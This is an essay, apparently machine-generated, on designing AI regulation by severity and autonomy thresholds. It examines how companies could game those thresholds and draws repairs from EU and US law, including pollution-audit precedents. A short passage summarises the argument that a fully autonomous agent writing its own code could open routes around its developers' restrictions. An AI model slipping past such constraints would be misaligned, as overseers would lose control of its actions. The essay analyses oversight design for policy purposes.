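A high threshold keeps attention on the gravest risks. If incidents become ten times as common each time their cost falls by a factor of ten, lowering the threshold from $1 billion to $10 million would produce 100 times as many reports, and a small office might miss the most serious ones. Developers' safety staff would also spend more time on ordinary fraud and less on biological weapons.

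Other laws already cover many smaller harms. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* contrasts the RAISE Act with most state AI laws, which deal with issues like bias and discrimination. According to MultiState, New York has separate rules on chatbots and on disclosing synthetic media. Each of the 40 frauds is already a serious crime, and its victims can sue the people behind it.

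But prosecuting the criminals doesn't make anyone responsible for noticing that one flaw in one model made all 40 frauds possible. The case for a high threshold is therefore a good reason to keep the figure at $1 billion, but a much weaker reason to require that the harm come from a single incident. A legislature could keep the figure and still count linked frauds together.

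## Would another way of combining the two tests work better?

System C, the imaginary program that runs a chemical plant's valves by itself, scores 8 for severity and 8 for autonomy. Suppose its owner lowers those scores without changing how the program works. The owner brings autonomy down to 5 by having a supervisor approve every command without looking, and severity down to 6 by counting each bad command as a separate incident. Both scores are now below their thresholds, which are still 7 for severity and 6 for autonomy. The multiplied score still covers the system, because 6 times 5 is 30 and it covers any system at 30 or above.

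| What the owner changes | Severity | Autonomy | Severity AND autonomy | Severity OR autonomy | Severity × autonomy, cut-off 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 8 | covered | covered | 64, covered |
| Adds the supervisor | 8 | 5 | exempt | covered | 40, covered |
| Splits the incidents | 6 | 8 | exempt | covered | 48, covered |
| Does both | 6 | 5 | exempt | exempt | 30, covered |

A system can escape the conjunctive rule with one false score but needs two to escape the disjunctive rule. The multiplied score still covers C after both changes, but losing one more point on either measure would exempt it.

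The disjunctive rule provides this extra protection by covering far more systems, including System A, whose settings an engineer enters by hand, and System B, which sorts office email. It would also cover the agents that sent meeting reminders in Anthropic's study, because they averaged 7.6 for autonomy.

The multiplied score covers fewer harmless systems, but the number 30 has no firm meaning, because ratings from 1 to 10 only rank systems. If the raters had given B, the email sorter, a 10 for autonomy instead of a 9, it would have scored 30, the same as the disguised chemical plant.

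### Using only one test

Some people would drop autonomy and regulate by severity alone. A chemical accident injures people just as badly if an engineer clicked "approve" first. Under such a rule, a company could not avoid regulation through nominal human review, a cautious manual or a label like "driver assistance". California's SB 53 already has no autonomy test for expert help with weapons of mass destruction.

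But a reviewer who catches 90% of errors reduces the expected harm, and a severity-only rule gives the company no credit for hiring one. The rule would also cover many ordinary tools, such as software that calculates the loads on a bridge. A legislature could soften the rule by counting good review as one way to comply, as the EU does for high-risk systems, instead of as grounds for exemption. The owner of System C could still avoid the rule by lowering the system's severity score to 6.

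Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, would instead regulate agents by how long they act without a person. He is mainly concerned with human extinction and other irreversible catastrophes. A designer can leave out obviously dangerous actions, such as launching a nuclear weapon. The remaining actions, such as searching the web or writing a document, may each be harmless, but nobody can be sure that thousands of them in a row are safe. Osogami also argues that regulators can't measure severity well because they don't know what would trigger a catastrophe, whereas an agent can record its own actions.

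In its simplest form, his rule would let an agent take T actions in a row once there was enough evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions carried very low risk. The developer would give a regulator a list of permitted actions, a limit on how many the agent could take alone, and evidence from shorter runs.

That evidence would be hard to collect. With 20 permitted actions, there are about 10 trillion possible ten-action sequences. Developers would also define what counts as one action, so a script containing 1,000 commands might count as one. An agent could continue past its limit under careful human supervision, which would make nominal review useful to developers again. With a limit of 50, an agent could take 1,000 actions if someone carelessly clicked "approve" 19 times. Osogami acknowledges that his approach can't stop malicious developers from exploiting loopholes, and he would rely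 on penalties. He presents it as a starting point that could work alongside other measures.

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that nobody should build fully autonomous AI systems, a limit that no paperwork would lift. The researchers, who work at the AI company Hugging Face, sort systems into five levels by how much of the program the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the fourth, the model chooses which of the developer's functions to run, when and how. At the fifth, the only level they call "fully autonomous", the model can write and run its own code "beyond predefined constraints".

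Mitchell and colleagues reason that developers of lower-level agents control what code the agent can reach, so they can, for example, block it from communicating with outsiders. But an agent that writes new code might create a route that nobody thought to block. They compared the benefits and risks of agents for values such as safety, privacy and accuracy, and found many foreseeable harms from full autonomy but no clear benefit. Supporters of fully autonomous systems hope these systems could help with problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control over even the most capable AI.

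They also point to a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and discovered the error. This is good evidence for giving reviewers independent information, but weaker evidence for banning agents that write code, since the computers in 1980 did not write code.

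A company couldn't escape the ban by adding a reviewer, because the ban depends on what the agent can do. But much would depend on what counts as a constraint. Most of the applications that Cihon and colleagues examined could run arbitrary code, and how tightly developers had confined them would determine whether they were fully autonomous. The ban also ignores severity, so it could prohibit an unconfined agent that writes video games but allow System C, if C only chooses among valve commands that its developer wrote.

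### Keeping both tests

The best reason for a conjunctive rule is that regulators can inspect only a limited number of systems. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 systems in a country pass the severity threshold, 300 pass the autonomy threshold and 30 pass both. A conjunctive rule covers the 30 systems that pass both, while a disjunctive rule covers the 370 that pass at least one. An office that can inspect 50 systems a year could inspect all 30 annually, but would need more than seven years to inspect all 370. A conjunctive rule also means that the owner of an autonomous email sorter doesn't have to prepare for a disaster the sorter couldn't cause.

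Even a narrow rule can create a lot of work. The EU's Digital Markets Act covers only seven companies. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament* (2026) counts seven investigations into whether they complied. After about two years, two had ended in fines, one had closed after Apple made changes, and four were still open.

The act itself combines two tests, and a company normally qualifies if it meets both. It must have at least €7.5 billion in annual EU turnover or a market value of €75 billion, and it must run a service with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026) argues that clear thresholds give companies legal certainty and let them assess themselves. That argument is persuasive for turnover and user numbers, which an auditor can check, but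 much less so for a phrase like "no meaningful human oversight".

Others would keep both tests but increase duties gradually. In the first section's graded matrix, System C needed approval before use, while System D needed only independent testing. If C's owner lowered its autonomy score to 5, C would be treated like D, so the owner would avoid needing approval but still have to pay for testing.

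Smaller steps also weaken the incentive to stay just below a boundary. If duties costing $5 million a year are added in ten equal steps, scoring one point lower saves a company at most $500,000 a year instead of the full $5 million. But more companies would be close to a boundary, and the regulator would have ten boundaries to defend.

A graded rule also needs a scale that works for very different jobs. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that existing rules for autonomous technology tend to test it for one activity. For example, the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 effectively provides for a driving test for self-driving cars. It's harder to design one test for an agent that can book a hotel, edit software and answer a customer's complaint.

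### Seven possible repairs

Combining the scores differently doesn't make them accurate. Legislators could add the following fixes to a conjunctive rule or to any of the alternatives.

| Repair | What it would block | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Classify a system by what it can do, unless a technical restriction prevents it | Relying on a manual or a stated purpose | Covers some abilities nobody uses, and officials must check the restrictions |
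| Presume that the rule applies and let the developer rebut this | Companies quietly exempting themselves | Takes time, and burdens some harmless systems |
| Define what a reviewer must be able to do | Nominal human review | Reviewers need training, time and testing |
| Add up related incidents | Splitting a large harm into small ones | Companies must investigate causes and look for links |
| Have outsiders check classifications | Favourable judgements by the developer | Fees, access to confidential data and scarce experts |
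| Reclassify after changes | Launching a cautious version and loosening it later | Repeated assessments |
| Forbid circumvention expressly | Dividing a service to stay below a threshold | Purpose can be hard to prove |

### Capability and enforceable limits

American air-pollution law already classifies factories by how much they could pollute. The EPA (2008), the federal environmental regulator, defines a plant's "potential to emit" as the most pollution allowed by its design and any limits that are enforceable in practice. If the strictest duties begin at 100 tons a year, a plant that could emit 150 can avoid them by accepting an enforceable limit of 95.

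Under a similar rule for AI, the payment agent with the bank password would count as able to make payments until its owner took the password away, regardless of what was in the manual.

The pollution rule shows how popular such an exception can become. In 2019, 27,498 American plants used permit limits to stay out of the "major" category, while 12,282 plants were in it, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Should Conduct More Oversight of Synthetic-Minor-Source Permitting* (2021). The auditors read 30 permits for natural gas sites in Colorado and Oklahoma and found that 23 did not fully follow the guidance on making limits enforceable. Some permits assumed that equipment would remove at least 95% of a pollutant without citing a test result or manufacturer's guarantee.

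The audit can't show how many plants exceeded the threshold, because the auditors checked permits rather than measuring emissions, and they sampled only 16 sites in one industry. The EPA might not have known either, because it didn't routinely review these permits. In a later audit, the EPA Office of Inspector General found that since at least 2006 the EPA had not ensured that two large agencies, in Texas and southern California, identified the plants closest to the threshold. An AI regulator that accepted technical restrictions would need to inspect them, because a company's settings page could give false reassurance just as a manual could.

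### Presumed coverage

Under the Digital Markets Act, a company that passes the numerical thresholds must notify the European Commission, which presumes that the act applies. The company can then argue that its service isn't an important gateway between businesses and their customers. By April 2026, the Commission had received 15 such rebuttals. It accepted seven outright, rejected three and investigated the other five. It exempted Gmail and Outlook.com partly because email uses open standards. The Commission can also apply the act to a service that doesn't meet the thresholds, as it did with Apple's iPadOS after an investigation.

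The seven successes suggest that rebuttals are more than a formality, but also that the thresholds covered services they shouldn't have. Decisions can be fairly quick. When Apple argued in November 2025 that Apple Ads and Apple Maps shouldn't be covered, the European Commission had 45 working days to assess its arguments, and it later exempted both.

Critics think the standard for rebuttal is too high. The International Center for Law & Economics objects that the Commission can reject arguments that do not "manifestly call into question" the presumption. The EU's General Court has upheld the Commission's approach, though TikTok's owner, ByteDance, has appealed. The figures show only how companies were classified, and CERRE's *Assessing and Improving the DMA's Impact* (2026) warns that existing reports aren't a good basis for judging what the act has achieved.

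The EU's AI Act similarly presumes that the most capable general-purpose models pose systemic risk. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, but can argue that the model "exceptionally" poses no such risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*.

The act lets providers exempt themselves from its rules for high-risk systems, but they must register the exempt systems and document their reasoning, which authorities can ask to see. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) reports that the Commission tried to abolish this registration requirement and failed. Registration gives officials a list of exempt systems to sample, which New York City lacks for its hiring law.

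Employment law shows what companies may do when they can't easily deny that a rule applies. A 2024 EU directive makes online work platforms prove that a worker is not an employee (European Labour Authority, 2025). Spain introduced a similar rule for couriers in 2021. Social Europe's *EU pushes to reclassify platform workers but how will platforms react* describes a study of three platforms during that rule's first year, which found that full compliance "cannot be taken for granted". Even the most compliant company gave couriers part-time contracts by default, while many worked close to full-time through overtime.

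A presumption can also go against the wishes of the people it is meant to protect. ECIPE's *Regulating the Working Conditions of Platform Work* suggests that most Spanish couriers preferred to stay self-employed. A count of reclassified workers would not show this drawback, though the couriers' preference doesn't prove that they would be better off self-employed.

### Better reviewers and linked incidents

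California's privacy regulations come closest to defining a capable reviewer, but businesses don't have to comply with that part until 2027, so there is no evidence yet of its effect. Mitchell and colleagues write that people need access to the environment where an agent is working to be able to say "no" when it goes wrong. A legislature could go further and grant the exemption only to companies whose reviewers catch, say, 90% of planted errors. That would be expensive for a small employer, but better than an exemption that protects nobody.

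The EU's cybersecurity rules for providers of digital services contain a model for handling linked incidents. Under the test reproduced in Springlex's *Article 4 Recurring incidents* (2024), incidents count as one if they happen at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause and together reach the financial threshold. Advisera's *Commission Implementing Regulation that supports NIS 2 directive* gives that threshold as a loss of more than €500,000 or 5% of the company's annual turnover, whichever is lower.

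A similar clause in SB 53 could have covered the 40 hypothetical frauds of $30 million each. If they all exploited one flaw in the model within six months, they would count as a single incident, even if 40 unrelated gangs committed them. California would have to adapt the European text, which counts losses to the company that reports the incident, because in this example the developer would report losses suffered by the fraud victims.

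A time limit would also leave a gap. If only losses within six months counted, losses from gangs that committed five frauds a month would total just $900 million in any six-month period. A longer period would require more record-keeping. A parallel EU rule, reproduced in *Chapter II*, requires financial firms to check for recurring incidents every month.

### Who pays the auditor

The best evidence for any of these repairs comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants. Half kept the usual system, in which the plant chose and paid its auditor. For the other half, the researchers made four changes:

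- They assigned auditors at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They had independent engineers repeat a random 20% of the readings without warning.
- In the second year, they tied auditors' pay to accuracy.

Under the usual system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading met the legal standard, and many of the false readings were just below the limit. Some audits cost less than taking the measurements would have. The changes reduced false reports of compliance by 80%. The plants also polluted less, and the dirtiest plants cut their pollution the most. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from hiring better people.

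Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they couldn't determine how much each one contributed. The results may also be hard to reproduce for AI, because two experts may disagree in good faith about whether a reviewer's involvement is "meaningful", whereas a second engineer can measure the same chimney. Still, New York's hiring law has employers arrange their own audits, and AI companies choose many of their outside evaluators. A regulator could assign the auditor and repeat some of the checks without settling every disagreement about definitions.

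### Changes and workarounds

Some laws require a new assessment when a product changes. The EU's AI Act exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before its new rules began, but Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that a significant design change triggers the full duties. For agents, the trigger would also have to include new tools and permissions, since a company can give an agent a bank password without redesigning it.

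Changes in the other direction are harder to handle. From 1995, a US policy known as "once in, always in" permanently kept plants that emitted large amounts of hazardous pollutants in the strict category, even after their emissions fell. Suppose the threshold is 10 tons a year and the required equipment cuts a plant's emissions from 40 tons to two. If the plant can then leave the strict category, it can run the equipment less and emit nearly 10 tons.

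The government withdrew the policy in 2018 and replaced it with a looser rule in 2020. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Once In Always In Guidance for Major Sources* records the EPA's forecast that this rule would add 919 to 1,258 tons of hazardous pollution a year. According to the Environmental Defense Fund, the government also stopped requiring that the limits plants use to escape the strict standards be federally enforceable. A partial restriction followed in 2024, but Congress repealed it in 2025, and the EPA reinstated the 2020 rule in January 2026.

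An AI company could do the same with reviewers. It might hire good ones because the law requires them, use their results to win a lower classification, then halve the time they get per case. A permanent classification would prevent this but remove the reward for making a system permanently safer. It would be fairer to lower the classification only while the company keeps the safeguard, but the regular tests would require more inspectors.

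An express ban on circumvention can cover tricks that the drafters didn't foresee. The Digital Markets Act's ban on splitting services, which Prighter reproduces, covers "contractual, commercial, technical or any other means". But a regulator may struggle to prove that a company split a service to stay below a threshold, since companies also reorganise for ordinary business reasons. Such a ban wouldn't help if criminals spread their frauds across several developers' models, because none of the developers would have split anything.
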